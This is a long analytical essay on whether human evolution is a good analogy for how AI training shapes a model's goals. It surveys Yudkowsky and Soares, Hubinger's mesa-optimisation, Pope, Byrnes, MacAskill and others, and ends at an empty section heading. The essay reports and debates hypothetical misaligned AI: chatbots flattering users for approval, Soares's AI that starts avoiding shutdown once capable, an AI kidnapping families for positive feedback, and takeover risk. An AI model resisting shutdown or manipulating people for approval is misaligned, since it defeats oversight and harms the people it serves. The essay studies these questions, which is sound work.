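Many people who try to predict the goals of AI systems start from human evolution, because we know how it turned out. Selection favoured gene variants that raised inclusive genetic fitness. People came to want food, sex, status and love, and pursuing these usually helped to spread their genes in the conditions of the time. New technology later let people satisfy some of these wants without that effect. Contraception allows sex without pregnancy, and the sweetener sucralose tastes sweet but provides no energy. If training works in a similar way, a model may earn a high score by pursuing something that is only correlated with the score, and keep pursuing it after the correlation ends.

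### From taste buds to AI

In 2007 Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, set out the biological half of this argument in *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers*. The title is a slogan from the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides. Fifty thousand years ago sugar and fat were scarce, so people who liked their taste ate better and left more children. Our taste buds are much the same today, but a scoop of ice cream has more sugar, fat and salt than anything those people could find.

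Yudkowsky separates the cause of a taste bud from its consequences. It exists because ancestors who liked sugar reproduced, but today it may lead people to overeat and have fewer children. He also argues that modern people are not doing whatever would have spread their genes among hunter-gatherers, because they don't work out what that would be and they eat chocolate, which hunter-gatherers didn't have. Another early essay, on the website Read the Sequences, describes a couple who are drawn together by signs of fertility and status but plan to use birth control. Their attraction works the same way whether or not it can lead to a child.

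Suppose a forager can find leaves (sweetness 1, energy 20), roots (sweetness 3, energy 50), fruit (sweetness 6, energy 60) and honey (sweetness 9, energy 300). One forager always takes the sweetest food and another always takes the food with the most energy. They make the same choice from any combination of the four, so selection can't favour either rule. If a drink with sweetness 12 and energy 0 is added, the first forager takes the drink and the second takes the honey. The two-parameter network had the same problem with inputs outside its training data.

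Hubinger and colleagues (2019) applied the argument to neural networks in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call the learning algorithm the base optimiser and the loss or reward it uses the base objective. If the trained network itself searches through possible plans for ones that do well by some standard, it is a mesa-optimiser, and that standard is its mesa-objective, which is one kind of learned goal. For example, a network that compares routes through a maze and takes the one that ends nearest a gold coin is a mesa-optimiser, but one that has memorised "turn left at the third corner" isn't, even if it always reaches the coin.

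In the biological example used by Hubinger and colleagues, evolution is the base optimiser and inclusive genetic fitness is roughly the base objective. Most organisms, such as plants, aren't trying to achieve anything. Humans do plan, but they rarely care how common their gene variants are, so pursuing their own goals in new ways can greatly reduce their fitness. Plants are as relevant to AI as humans are, because a network may perform well without having goals. Hubinger and colleagues avoided an older term, "optimization daemon", partly because it came from discussions about humans and evolution and made the network sound too much like a person.

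In a passage quoted in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, Yudkowsky later added that contraception and other advanced technology arrived in one burst, late in the growth of human intelligence and very fast compared with natural selection. A model might similarly behave well throughout training and depart from its developers' intentions only once it is capable enough to have new options.

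All of this reached a wide audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares. Its fourth chapter makes the comparison with evolution. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) explains how the comparison applies to AI. Developers can't directly make a model want to help people, so they train it on outward signs such as approval. A model with more power than it had in training might find that drugging people produces more approval than helping them. Or it might have a stranger preference, best satisfied by something as far from human well-being as sucralose is from sugar.

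*Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, in the book's online supplement, uses squirrels to explain why a process would find the cruder drive first. A squirrel that understood winter could store nuts as part of a plan to survive and breed. It would probably do better than real squirrels, which in a few studies left 70 per cent or more of their hidden nuts unrecovered. But such a plan needs a sophisticated brain, and squirrels had to survive winters long before they could have evolved one, so selection produced a compulsion to hoard instead. Yudkowsky and Soares think gradient descent also favours whatever improves the score most easily. They suggest that this is why chatbots flatter users, since "get the person's approval" often fits the training data as well as "help the person" does.

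### What follows from one example?

Human evolution shows that a process can select a system for one effect and produce a system that pursues something else. One example is enough to establish this modest conclusion, and even people who dislike the analogy usually accept it. It follows that a model does not necessarily value honesty just because its training rewarded honest answers.

Yudkowsky and Soares go much further. In a passage that the economist Robin Hanson quotes in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, they call a mature AI's preferences "complicated, practically impossible to predict, and vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own". They also expect a sufficiently powerful AI with such preferences to kill everyone, mostly as a side effect of using the world's resources for something else. To get from human evolution to these conclusions, one needs several more premises:

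- The trained system has learned goals, and isn't just a collection of habits.
- Its goals fit the developers' intentions in training but depart from them widely in new conditions.
- Nobody could have predicted the departure by looking at what the training rewarded.
- The developers fail to notice the problem in tests, or can't fix it.
- The system becomes too powerful for people to stop, and its goals give it little reason to spare them.

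Human evolution is some evidence that a selection process can produce goals very different from what it selected for. It provides almost no evidence about testing, because nobody tested early humans.

It is less clear whether human evolution shows that goals are unpredictable. In *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue between an optimist and a pessimist, the optimist suggests that aliens who watched ancient humans could have predicted that civilised humans would care about sex, sugar and fun. The pessimist agrees that sane aliens could, but thinks they would also predict that today's chatbots will end up caring about things we have no words for. The disagreement is easier to follow if we separate a drive from its later products. An alien who knew that humans liked sweetness could not have described sucralose, but could have predicted that people would enjoy whatever sweet things they invented.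 Knowing an AI's drives would be a large part of what matters to someone trying to make it safe. But the drive for sweetness looks obvious to us because we already know what humans turned out to like.

Hanson objects that the argument would also apply to our own descendants. They too will change through selection and learning, so by the same reasoning we couldn't predict what they will want and should expect them to kill anyone weaker. A commenter on the essay replies that values survive when those who hold them deliberately pass them on, just as an engine may still work after someone who understands engines changes its blueprint, though random changes would ruin it. This seems a good answer about descendants. But it makes the outcome for AI depend on how much developers understand and control, and we can't learn about that from evolution, which had no developers.

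### What can developers do that evolution couldn't?

The philosopher Will MacAskill made this his main objection to the analogy in his review of the book. He argued that evolution was not directed at producing animals that would maximise fitness in unfamiliar surroundings, whereas AI developers will try to produce models that behave well in them. Developers can observe a model in many environments, including ones designed to provoke bad behaviour, and can at least partly examine its internal workings. They can shape an individual model in fine detail throughout training, while selection acts on brains indirectly, through the genomes that build them. They can also train against any desire for power, whereas evolution strongly rewarded such desires. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, adds that nobody could pause evolution to check its progress, and that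 it was not run by companies with laws to follow and customers to satisfy.

Jeremy Gillen, an alignment researcher, thinks MacAskill misread the book. In Gillen's reconstruction, the book uses evolution only to support the claim that the link between what one training run rewards and what the resulting system prefers is complicated, and that nobody understands it well. The book then makes further claims, that some of the complications are hard to spot and fix, and that some may appear only after an AI has reflected on its preferences and corrected itself, or has built other AIs. Its claim that nobody could remove them all with present knowledge depends on these further claims. MacAskill's list covers everything developers do around a training run, so on this reading it is an objection to the further claims rather than to the analogy.

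Critics answered that few readers would find such a narrow claim in the book. They also thought the book should have explained what happens when developers inspect a partly trained model and adjust it. Gillen didn't remember the book discussing this either, but thought the omission mattered little for general readers. In Gillen's view, they could work it out if they accepted that errors in a model's goals are hard to see in its behaviour and that fixes often fail to carry over to new situations.

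Gillen's version is the better argument, because each step can support the claim it is used for. But its conclusion depends mostly on the claims about spotting and fixing problems, which human evolution doesn't support. MacAskill's list therefore counts against the book's conclusion on either reading, even if not against the analogy.

Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky and Soares, makes the argument without evolution in *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He argues that training for success tends to produce minds with many internal drives that happen to balance in a way that succeeds in training. He says current models show a mess of conflicting drives, and developers' fixes look shallow, since a model that has learned to refuse a request in one language may comply when the user switches to Portuguese. Every step is about AI, so people can check it directly.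 If the steps hold up, evolution serves only to explain the idea.

Bensinger also doubts that gradual progress would make testing reliable. Suppose a ruler gives a general one new soldier a day. However slowly the army grows, it eventually becomes large enough for a coup, and the general's good behaviour before then is weak evidence of how he will behave afterwards. MacAskill replied that this doesn't justify near-certainty of disaster. He asked how anyone can be so confident that all the safety work people might do, including work done with the help of AI, will be insufficient. He puts the existential risk from AI at between 1 and 10 per cent. In a conversation that Bensinger posted in the same discussion, a critic who signs as Buck says that the book fails to justify its central claim, that disaster is overwhelmingly likely, and that much weaker claims would support many of the same decisions.

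Part of this dispute is about how companies will behave. In *Max Harms's Shortform*, Max Harms agrees with MacAskill that the analogy is of limited value and that careful training could make a model fairly robust to new conditions. He would want developers to choose a clear goal, train for it in varied and adversarial environments, test the model in strange new ones, and start again from scratch if it failed. But he predicts that the first company to build human-level AI won't put much effort into this. He may be right, though we would have to study companies to find out.

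Yudkowsky and Soares accept that gradient descent and natural selection differ greatly, but think the differences make things worse. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, they suggest that humans evolved real honesty and friendship partly because a small genome couldn't encode a complete guide to lying. A network has room for far more patterns, so it could learn to imitate a friend without becoming one. They also doubt that evolution would produce human values again if it started over from something like a jellyfish. This is a reasonable case for uncertainty, but if values depend so heavily on the details of the process, human evolution is also a poor guide to what a different process will produce.

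### How far have people departed from fitness?

The world's average birth rate has fallen from about five children per woman in the 1960s to between 2.2 and 2.3 now, by United Nations estimates. A population needs about 2.1 to replace itself. Many rich countries are well below that, and South Korea is below one. Roughly half of all women aged 15 to 49 use contraception. But the world's population has grown from about one billion in 1800 to 8.3 billion, by Kraus's figure. Surveys in Europe and the United States also usually find that people consider two or more children ideal, which is often more than they have. Some of the fall in births must therefore come from obstacles such as housing costs or the lack of a partner, and not from people ceasing to want children.

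Fitness is relative, so none of these totals measures it. Smaller families throughout a country, or medicine that saves everyone's children, can change how fast the population grows without favouring any gene variant. Curiosity and other drives with no direct link to reproduction led to industry and so to billions more people, but selection could not have favoured those drives for a benefit that everyone shared. This weakens the case of some defenders of evolution's record, who cite that growth as evidence.

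A more relevant test is whether people pass up chances to have more descendants than those around them, and they do. In 2023 a Dutch court ordered a sperm donor to stop after he had fathered at least 550 children, more than 200 times the average. Few men could match that, because demand for donor sperm is limited. But Yudkowsky and Soares point out in *A lot of people want kids* that sperm banks have to pay donors. If men wanted above all to spread their genes, they would pay the banks. They add that most tyrants didn't use their power to have thousands of children.

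Sucralose and contraception are less clear-cut examples of human motives diverging from genetic fitness than they seem. Sucralose shows that people like sweetness for its own sake, but it doesn't show that this now harms their fitness, since someone who already eats too much may be healthier with a calorie-free drink. Family planning is also older than contraception. Kaj Sotala points out in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* that people have always limited their families, sometimes by infanticide or neglect, and that family size has tended to follow the economic value of children. In a hard year, raising three children well might leave more grandchildren than raising six badly. So a small family doesn't prove that someone's motives have diverged from fitness, and it is too simple to say that technology suddenly separated the two.

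Selection has also had little time to respond to modern contraception. A variant that gave its carriers 20 per cent more children under modern conditions would spread only as fast as the green beetles did. In the little more than two generations since the contraceptive pill went on sale in 1960, it would have gone from 10 per cent of the population to about 14 per cent. People today therefore have drives that selection shaped before modern contraception, and later generations may want children more. A model with fixed parameters wouldn't adapt in this way unless its developers retrained it, which they could do in weeks.

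### Is a partial success good enough?

Some people conclude from the same record that evolution did rather well. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* measures success by the number of copies of the genes that define humans. Chimpanzees, by comparison, number in the low hundreds of thousands. On a scale where 0 is complete failure and 1 is mild success, humans score far above 1, while arguments for AI doom predict a score near 0. A comment in *Are humans misaligned with evolution* goes further, arguing that human genes spread this widely without people needing to have the goal of copying them. Likewise, an AI company might get good work from a model that doesn't share the company's aims, for as long as the model's own aims lead to good work.

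*Have we really forsaken natural selection* argues that humans are "weirdly aligned" with selection in a broader sense, because selection favours whatever tends to exist and people want to go on existing. But this replaces the spread of genes with a standard so weak that even a mountain meets it. A better argument that selection partly succeeded in shaping what people want is that most people want children, love them and work to keep them alive. Those motives are close to what selection favoured, even if few people have ever wanted to maximise the frequency of a gene variant.

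Yudkowsky and Soares reply that current numbers reflect only the options people have had so far. They imagine a treatment that replaces all the DNA in a child's cells with other machinery, prevents every illness and leaves the child's personality unchanged. They expect that almost all parents would choose it once it was cheap and proven. If so, parents care about their children and not about their DNA. The pessimist in *The Standard Analogy* makes the same point using the example of people who move their minds into computers and see no reason to keep their DNA.

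One objection is that selection acts on inherited traits, whatever carries them. If the new machinery passed the parents' traits on to grandchildren, it would serve the same function as genes, and choosing it would not be a failure by evolution's standard. The example works only if the treatment breaks inheritance. Parents might still choose it then, but it is harder to be sure, because any children they went on to have would be no more like them than a stranger's. The prediction about parents, used here as evidence for a prediction about AI, is also unverified. It may well be correct, but it concerns humans with powers they don't have.

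How reassuring partial success is depends on which human drive a model's goals would resemble. If an AI cared about people as most parents care about their children, its care would probably survive a great deal of new technology. If its goals were more like a sweet tooth, which calorie-free sweeteners can satisfy, it would abandon people for the first good substitute. Evolution produced both kinds of drive in humans, so we can't infer from human evolution which kind a training run will produce.

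## Should a trained network be compared to a brain or to a genome?

People who compare training to human evolution treat gradient descent as the counterpart of natural selection and the trained network as the counterpart of a person. Natural selection shapes brains only indirectly. It changes how common gene variants are, and genes guide the growth of a brain, which then learns from experience for decades. Gradient descent changes the network directly. If a trained network corresponds to an adult brain, then training corresponds to what happens between birth and adulthood, and evolution may be the wrong process to draw lessons from.

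### The genomic bottleneck

A human genome has about 3 billion DNA bases. Each base is one of four letters, which takes two bits to record, so the whole genome fits into about 750 megabytes, much of it repetitive. The language model Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, which take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, over a thousand times as much. A human brain has about 100 trillion connections between neurons, so even if every base described the brain, the genome would hold less than a ten-thousandth of a bit for each connection. It therefore only has room for rules for growing a brain that learns the rest, not for a wiring plan. Neuroscientists call this limit the genomic bottleneck.

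Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, builds on this difference in *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI* (2022). (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can.) Evolution shaped the brain's learning process and its reward circuitry, the parts that make some experiences pleasant and others painful. Pope argues that once we know those two things and the environment a person grew up in, knowing about evolution doesn't help us predict that person's values. He is right, but the same holds for any cause that works through an intermediate one. Someone who knew a model's code, data and reward exactly could predict its values without knowing anything about the company that trained it, even though the company shaped the model.

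Pope has a better argument about fitness itself. No ancestral human had the concept of inclusive genetic fitness, so none valued it more than others did, and selection can't favour a trait that doesn't vary. Pope quotes Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, who describes the same obstacle in the brain. Reward strengthens the thoughts that led to it, so a person who never thinks about fitness can't come to value it. The only alternative was for the genome to encode a model of DNA and heredity. Hubinger and colleagues noted in 2019 that this would have taken far more description than a liking for food.

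A language model encounters the ideas of honesty and human welfare many times before post-training begins, so developers can reward thoughts that involve them. Evolution could not do the same, because the brains it shaped did not already contain the relevant concepts. But the reward could still strengthen other thoughts instead, since seeking approval may earn the same reward as being honest.

### One training run or two?

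*Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* (Pope, 2023; also titled *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*) argues that ancestral and modern humans are two training runs, in which the same learning method met different data. The usual argument instead treats the ancestral environment as training and the modern world as deployment. Pope rejects this because a modern child's brain has been learning from sweets since infancy, so it was not trained in the ancestral environment and then moved to the modern one.

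An engineer can test how the two-parameter network generalises by training it on an input of 2 and then trying an input of 10. If the engineer instead trains a fresh network on other examples, it gets different parameters, so its behaviour shows nothing about how the first network would have handled an input of 10. On Pope's account, comparing ancestral with modern behaviour is like comparing the two networks.

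This fits learned tastes, such as a craving for one brand of cola. It fits sweetness less well, because sweet receptors and the pleasure they trigger are largely innate. They used to reward people for eating energy-rich food, but in today's environment they also reward people for drinking sucralose. The human case is then an example of a reward that suited one set of data but not the next, and developers can choose such a reward too. Users' approval, for example, may be a sensible reward at first but become a bad one once users can no longer check the answers.

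Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, makes a related complaint in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* (2023). If human values depend entirely on the details of what each brain learns from, he argues, a model's values should depend just as heavily on its data and training conditions. Companies change both with every new model, so Mowshowitz doesn't see why this dependence should reassure anyone. This is a fair reply to an optimist, but it doesn't refute Pope's narrower point that people's taste for modern desserts is not a test of how fixed parameters behave on new inputs.

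### Reward circuits and adult values

Pope's alternative is to compare training with learning within a lifetime. Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, prefers the same comparison and sets it out in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (2025), roughly as follows:

| In humans | In AI |
|---|---|
| the genome | the code that sets up and runs training |
| innate drives | the reward function |
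| learning within a lifetime | training |
| how an adult thinks and acts | how the trained network behaves |
| evolution | at most, an automated search over a few settings in the code |

Seen this way, the relation between reward and values looks much more regular. In Pope's example, a person who grew up with dogs and loves them probably doesn't want a future without dogs, and would be unlikely to wipe them out if given enormous power. People also keep valuing the things that were rewarding even when something else would produce more reward. Most would refuse to press a button that stimulated their reward circuits as strongly as possible but killed a member of their family. Filan (2023) interviewed Pope as a leading researcher in shard theory, which builds on these similarities between AI training and human learning.

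Researchers can also observe more of human learning than of human evolution. Human intelligence evolved once, long ago, under pressures that nobody can measure well, whereas billions of people are learning now. In 2022 Pope put about 60 per cent of the weight on human learning as evidence about how goals relate to training objectives, 4 per cent on evolution and 36 per cent on everything else, including machine learning. He later added that he had moved a lot of weight to results from machine learning. That seems the right direction, because people grow up in different places but share nearly the same innate drives, so studying them can't show what the same learning method would produce under a very different reward function.

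How the drives work is uncertain. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes Byrnes's theory, in which the brain has a learning subsystem, mainly the cortex and a few other regions, and a mostly fixed steering subsystem in the hypothalamus and brainstem. The steering subsystem supplies the rewards. It has no concept of "a scientist whose work I admire", yet people feel shame when they make a mistake in front of one. Byrnes proposes that circuits in the learning subsystem learn to predict the steering subsystem's reactions, such as flinching or crying, and so connect learned concepts to innate responses.

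Young songbirds give some support to this picture. They memorise an adult's song, and while they practise, dopamine neurons respond to how closely each note matches the memory, so an innate instinct to copy uses something the bird had to learn. The signal changes when the bird sings to a mate. A study of mice also found a disproportionate share of the brain's cell types in the regions that Byrnes assigns to steering, which makes sense if evolution specified those regions in more detail than the rest. The theory is far from validated in its details, according to Asterisk. If it is roughly right, human kindness depends on an elaborate set of training signals, for which the single score that developers often use is a crude substitute.

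Learning within a lifetime can also go wrong by fitting the reward too closely. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* gives the example of an AI that learns to value positive human feedback and kidnaps people's families to get it. Byrnes sees a milder version in human culture, where ice cream, video games and fentanyl stimulate innate drives more directly than anything that came before. Whether a model would resemble the dog lover or the addict may depend on how long the reward keeps shaping its motives after it has discovered new ways to get that reward.

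### Why the difference may be bad news

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that natural selection worked on a small genome, while gradient descent adjusts every parameter of a network. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they estimate that selection could encode only a handful of bits per generation. They say gradient descent takes in more information from a thousand batches of text than selection encodes in genes over a thousand generations. They suspect that this limit on selection led humans to develop real honesty and friendship, which a network with room for more information could merely imitate.

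They add that a network can predict what a drunk person will say without getting drunk. Such imitation is certainly possible, but spare capacity allows a network to learn a separate pattern for every situation without requiring it to. Whether it does so or learns something more general that covers them all depends on its inductive bias, and we can't work that out from the size of the genome. Their example also soon became outdated. They guessed that the language models of 2024 were mostly large collections of shallow patterns, partly because Llama 3.1 405B performs only about 500 operations in sequence for each token, but by August 2025 they already thought the newest models were less shallow.

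*Human Values Are Contingent*, from the same supplement, describes another shortcut. Early humans who needed to predict other people could use their own brains as a ready-made model. They could imagine being the other person, and what they imagined affected their own feelings, which may be why people wince when a rock lands on someone else's toe. A network starts with random parameters and nothing like a human brain to reuse, so it has to model people from the outside.

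Yudkowsky and Soares present this account of how empathy arose as a guess, and it applies to the comparison with a human lifetime as much as to the comparison with evolution. A child learns to care about others with the help of machinery that a network lacks at the start. The account leaves open what a network has by the end of training. A model that has learned to write in the voice of thousands of people might represent their pain and its own situation in overlapping parts of itself, or in separate ones. Researchers can look for such overlap inside a network, but not inside the ancestors in the story.

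### Where does pretraining fit?

So far, "training" has meant learning from reward. But most language models first go through a long stage of learning to predict text, and careful thinkers disagree about where that stage fits in the analogy.

In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander compares training a network to learning within a lifetime. He describes two nested loops. In the outer loop, evolution designed the brain's learning methods, and AI companies design a model's. In the inner loop, according to a theory called predictive coding, the brain learns by predicting its next sensory input and correcting its errors, much as a model does with tokens. Neither loop determines what the resulting thoughts are about. A person working on a sum isn't thinking about reproduction, and a monk can choose celibacy with a brain that evolution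 shaped for reproduction. Similarly, when researchers at Anthropic studied how the model Claude predicts the end of a line, they found that it tracks its position with a curve in six dimensions, a mechanism that the phrase "next-token prediction" doesn't suggest.

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, instead compares evolution to pretraining, which he calls "our crappy evolution" in a 2025 post that MarketNews reproduces. An animal is born with a brain that evolution has already set up, whereas a network's billions of parameters start out random and need a great deal of information before learning from reward can work. Nobody is going to rerun evolution, but the internet has a huge amount of text to train on. In *The space of minds*, however, Karpathy contrasts animals, which could die if they fail at almost any task, with models, which mostly imitate text and then learn to collect rewards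 and users' approval. He thinks people who picture a model as an animal will predict its behaviour badly.

In Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, suggests that pretraining and reinforcement learning both lie somewhere between evolution and human learning. He points out that models need trillions of tokens, while humans need far fewer words. Someone who hears 20,000 words a day for twenty years hears about 150 million, and a trillion is several thousand times as many.

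These comparisons conflict less than they seem to. Karpathy's is about what a learner has when it begins to learn from reward, Alexander's is about the error signal that changes the learner, and Amodei's is about how much data it needs. None of them is about which goals the learner ends up with.

Models can also learn after training. Amodei recalls that an early model, shown a list of house sizes and prices, could continue the pattern although it had never seen that list. Its parameters stayed fixed, and it adapted using only the text in its context window, the stretch of text that a model can take into account at once. People who favour the evolution analogy can reply that this is the inner process Pope said was missing. On their view, training on many texts corresponds to evolution over many generations, and reading one conversation corresponds to a lifetime.

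The reply is good as far as structure goes, but gradient descent shapes how a model uses its context much more closely than evolution shapes how a brain learns. Selection acts on one weak signal, the number of surviving offspring, after decades of learning inside a brain. Gradient descent receives an error for every token the model predicts during pretraining, so it corrects the way the model uses its context thousands of times within a single long document. In reinforcement learning, the signal may come only once, at the end of a long task, which is more like evolution.

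### The sharp left turn

Evolution also produced a sudden change in what one species could do. Chimpanzees and humans have similar brains by the standards of the animal kingdom, yet only humans build aircraft. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares expects a similar change in AI, which he calls a "sharp left turn". He expects that a system will at some point master fields far from anything in its training, as people reached the Moon without generations of selection for rocket engineering, and that its abilities will carry over to the new situations without its good behaviour.

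Soares imagines a company that has trained an AI, in a range of games, to let its operators switch it off. The AI passes every test and answers moral questions well. Then it becomes much more capable and starts to avoid being switched off, because it can now work out that being switched off would interfere with whatever it is pursuing. He doesn't assume that the AI redesigns itself, since humans outstripped other animals without being able to rewire their own brains.

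Soares's reason is that the world corrects mistaken beliefs but not goals. An engineer with a false theory of steel will see bridges fall down, but one who understands steel perfectly well can still want to build bridges nobody needs. Many different tasks therefore push a system towards the same accurate ways of thinking, while nothing similar pushes it towards the goals its developers intended. This asymmetry is real, but it shows only that greater competence won't fix a bad goal. Soares's argument also requires that a system with a good goal will lose it as it grows more competent.

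The opposite view, which Byrnes attributes to Pope and to Beren Millidge, is that good behaviour should generalise further than ability. People usually know what they want long before they know how to get it. Someone with no idea how to make a deadly virus can still be firmly against making one, and a model that had learned this attitude could apply it to methods nobody has invented yet. Byrnes replies that this assumes the attitude is firm enough to survive as the AI keeps discovering new options and new ways of looking at things. The two sides disagree about whether it is, so neither can assume the answer.

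*Evolution Solved Alignment* suggests, against Soares, that if intelligence often led a species to abandon reproduction, we should find traces of intelligent dinosaurs or elephant cities that died out. But we would also find no traces if hardly any species became that intelligent, which seems more likely, so humans are still our only case.

### Why did humans take off?

Pope thinks he can explain that case. In most animals, he says, what an individual learns is lost when it dies, and only genes reach the next generation. If a brain makes two updates a second, which is a conservative assumption, it makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one. Once humans could teach one another, part of what they learned accumulated across generations. Even if only one ten-thousandth of it lasted, culture would advance about 100,000 times faster than genetic change.

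The figures are only illustrative, because the fraction that lasts is a guess. If it were one in a hundred million, culture would be only 12 times as fast. The estimate also treats an update to one brain as equal to a generation of selection across a whole species. Pope expects the brain's update to be better, but nobody has a common unit for comparing the two. These doubts don't undermine the form of the explanation, which is that each generation learned a great deal that was lost until culture began to preserve it.

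Pope argues that AI developers have no such store to unlock. They put most of their computing power into training one large model, rather than running billions of steps of learning, deleting the result and adjusting the code slightly. OpenAI, for example, predicted some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models that used a thousandth to a ten-thousandth of the computing power. Researchers have tried training with an inner and an outer loop, but one well-known method used only 10 to 40 times as much computing power in the inner loop as in the outer, and later work got about the same results with almost no computing in the inner loop. Companies train each new model from scratch, but if each model uses four times as much computing power as the one before, all its predecessors together used only a third as much as the newest. Reusing their training perfectly would therefore not produce a leap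 as large as the human one.

In *We don't understand what happened with culture enough* (2023), Jan Kulveit disputes the biology. Animals already pass on information without genes. Parents teach, young animals imitate, hormones carry signals before birth, and beavers leave dams behind. In two regions of the monkey cortex, about 10 per cent of neurons respond both when a monkey performs an action and when it watches another do so, and these neurons seem suited to learning by imitation. If animals have been able to pass on what they learned for so long, it is odd that there was still so much to gain from doing so.

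Kulveit suggests that culture was a new kind of process, a second evolutionary search in which ideas compete and spread between brains. In a toy version, a short 128-bit string is a magic spell that makes anyone who repeats it much fitter. Animals could have had ample capacity to pass on the string long before any of them came across it. Fitness would then jump suddenly once they did, and no one could have predicted the jump by measuring that capacity.

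A commenter answers that only symbolic language, not imitation or beaver dams, can carry general knowledge about the world. That defends part of Pope's account, but Kulveit can accept it, since language is the sort of invention that might arrive suddenly. The timing also makes any single explanation difficult. *Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old but took up farming only about 12,000 years ago, so there may have been several jumps with several causes. If so, Pope hasn't shown that the mechanism behind the human case is absent from AI, and Soares can't claim to know that it is present. Kulveit distrusts strong conclusions in either direction.

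Kulveit also doubts that AI training wastes as little experience as Pope says. If a user explains something new to GPT-4 and then opens a fresh conversation, the explanation is lost. Pope attributed this same waste to animals before culture. Suppose a company trains a model on 20 trillion tokens and the model then processes 1,000 trillion in conversations. The model loses fifty times as much experience as it trained on, except for what the company saves for later training or the model keeps in notes. That ratio is far below a billion but not negligible, and companies have good commercial reasons to stop discarding this experience.

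### When AI does the research

Pope described two ways AI progress could become rapid. AI systems might contribute to AI research, with progress speeding up sharply around the time they contribute more than people do, or they might seek out new training data themselves. He expected both to be less abrupt than the rise of human culture and easier to manage, because developers could experiment along the way.

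Mowshowitz thinks these routes resemble culture closely enough to be a problem for Pope's argument, because AI that improves the training of AI is much like humans working out how to teach humans. He also thinks the inner process only has to outrun whatever is supposed to control it, which doesn't require a billionfold gap between the inner and outer processes. When culture changed slowly, groups that discouraged having children, such as celibate religious orders, stayed small. Modern culture changes within a lifetime, too fast for selection on genes to keep up.

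The first route is no longer hypothetical. Amodei told Patel in February 2026 that AI was writing 90 per cent of the lines of code at Anthropic, and AI systems now do a growing share of research at the leading companies. He also rightly called lines of code a very weak measure. If AI does 90 per cent of the work on a new training method a hundred times faster than people could, and people do the rest at their old speed, the whole job gets only about nine times faster. If AI then takes over the last 10 per cent, the whole job becomes a hundred times faster. Years of steady automation could therefore end in an abrupt change, as Mowshowitz expects, unless some step can't be sped up, which might be true of waiting for a large training run to finish.

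Soares's prediction is also about whether good behaviour survives a rapid gain in capability. Pope listed eight alignment techniques and eleven recent advances in capability, which makes 88 pairs, and expected no advance to make any technique fail. He thought ordinary engineering would resolve smaller conflicts, except perhaps those involving methods that depend on a network's internal structure. He based this on judgment and suggested that others test randomly chosen pairs. Mowshowitz objects that all of the advances came from models of similar ability, whereas the fear is about much more capable ones. That objection can be checked without a theory about early humans, and each new generation of models makes it easier to check.

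Pope considered the second route riskier, because a model gets its values mainly from its data, and training on the output of earlier models could have effects that build up slowly. He was somewhat reassured that the need for new experiments would limit how far an AI could go by refining its own data. Byrnes calls this nonsense, because some scientists make far more progress than others from the same measurements, and the published literature is full of results that nobody has analysed properly. An AI with good judgment about which ideas are coherent could make a lot of progress before it needed new experiments.

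Byrnes replaces evolution with a story about a minor goddess called Ev. A hundred thousand years ago, she designs humans to spread their genes, gives them sensible drives, tests them in Africa and leaves. When she returns in 2025, she finds contraception, video games and people taking drugs to curb the hunger she gave them. Ev designs a learning method and its rewards, as programmers do, so Pope's objection about genomes and brains doesn't apply to her. But developers can watch their systems, whereas Ev was away for 100,000 years. Pope likewise thought that to repeat the human case, a developer would have to let a vastly more powerful inner process run without supervision, which he considered insane. Developers would have more reason to do this once AI systems write the training code, choose the data and grade the results, because each remaining human check would then slow down everything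 else.

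## Is selective breeding or market competition a better comparison?

A breeder looks over each litter and decides which animals will have offspring, whereas Byrnes's goddess Ev left her humans alone for 100,000 years. Like breeders, AI developers inspect their models and decide what to keep, so some people who distrust the comparison with natural selection prefer the breeding analogy. It describes one developer shaping one model. But many companies release models, and customers help decide which ones spread, so competition may favour traits that no developer chose.

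### Breeding for friendliness

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, suggested the breeding comparison in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), a response to Yudkowsky. He considers natural selection a weak analogy for training because people can shape training deliberately. He says breeding suggests "a different and much more tentative conclusion". He thinks humans bred for friendliness and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction) would quite likely have both traits, at least within the range of behaviour we see today. If the smartest of these friendly humans kept running the programme carefully, he thinks it might break down only at abilities far beyond ours. He offers little argument for these judgments.

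In January 2026 another supporter of the selective breeding comparison used dogs as an example, arguing that because people bred dogs to get on with people, it is odd to judge them by how well they would spread their genes in the wild. Dogs have smaller adrenal glands than wolves and lower resting levels of the stress hormone cortisol. Many breeds hardly ever attack anyone unprovoked, and most of those that do were bred for aggression.

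Like AI developers, breeders have some of the advantages over evolution that MacAskill lists, such as control of the environment, but developers have much finer control. A breeder has to wait for a useful variant to appear and can only choose whole animals, so a gentle dog with bad hips may pass on both traits. Gradient descent adjusts each parameter separately and can build on concepts, such as human welfare, that a model has already learned from text.

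Breeding for affection could succeed and still leave people badly off. A vastly intelligent dog might love having an owner but decide that it could have a better one, who never went to work and threw the ball all day. It might then replace real people with owners like that. Someone choosing affectionate puppies cannot tell a dog that cares about its owner's life from one that cares only about having an owner, because both behave the same way in a kennel.

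### What else changed in the foxes?

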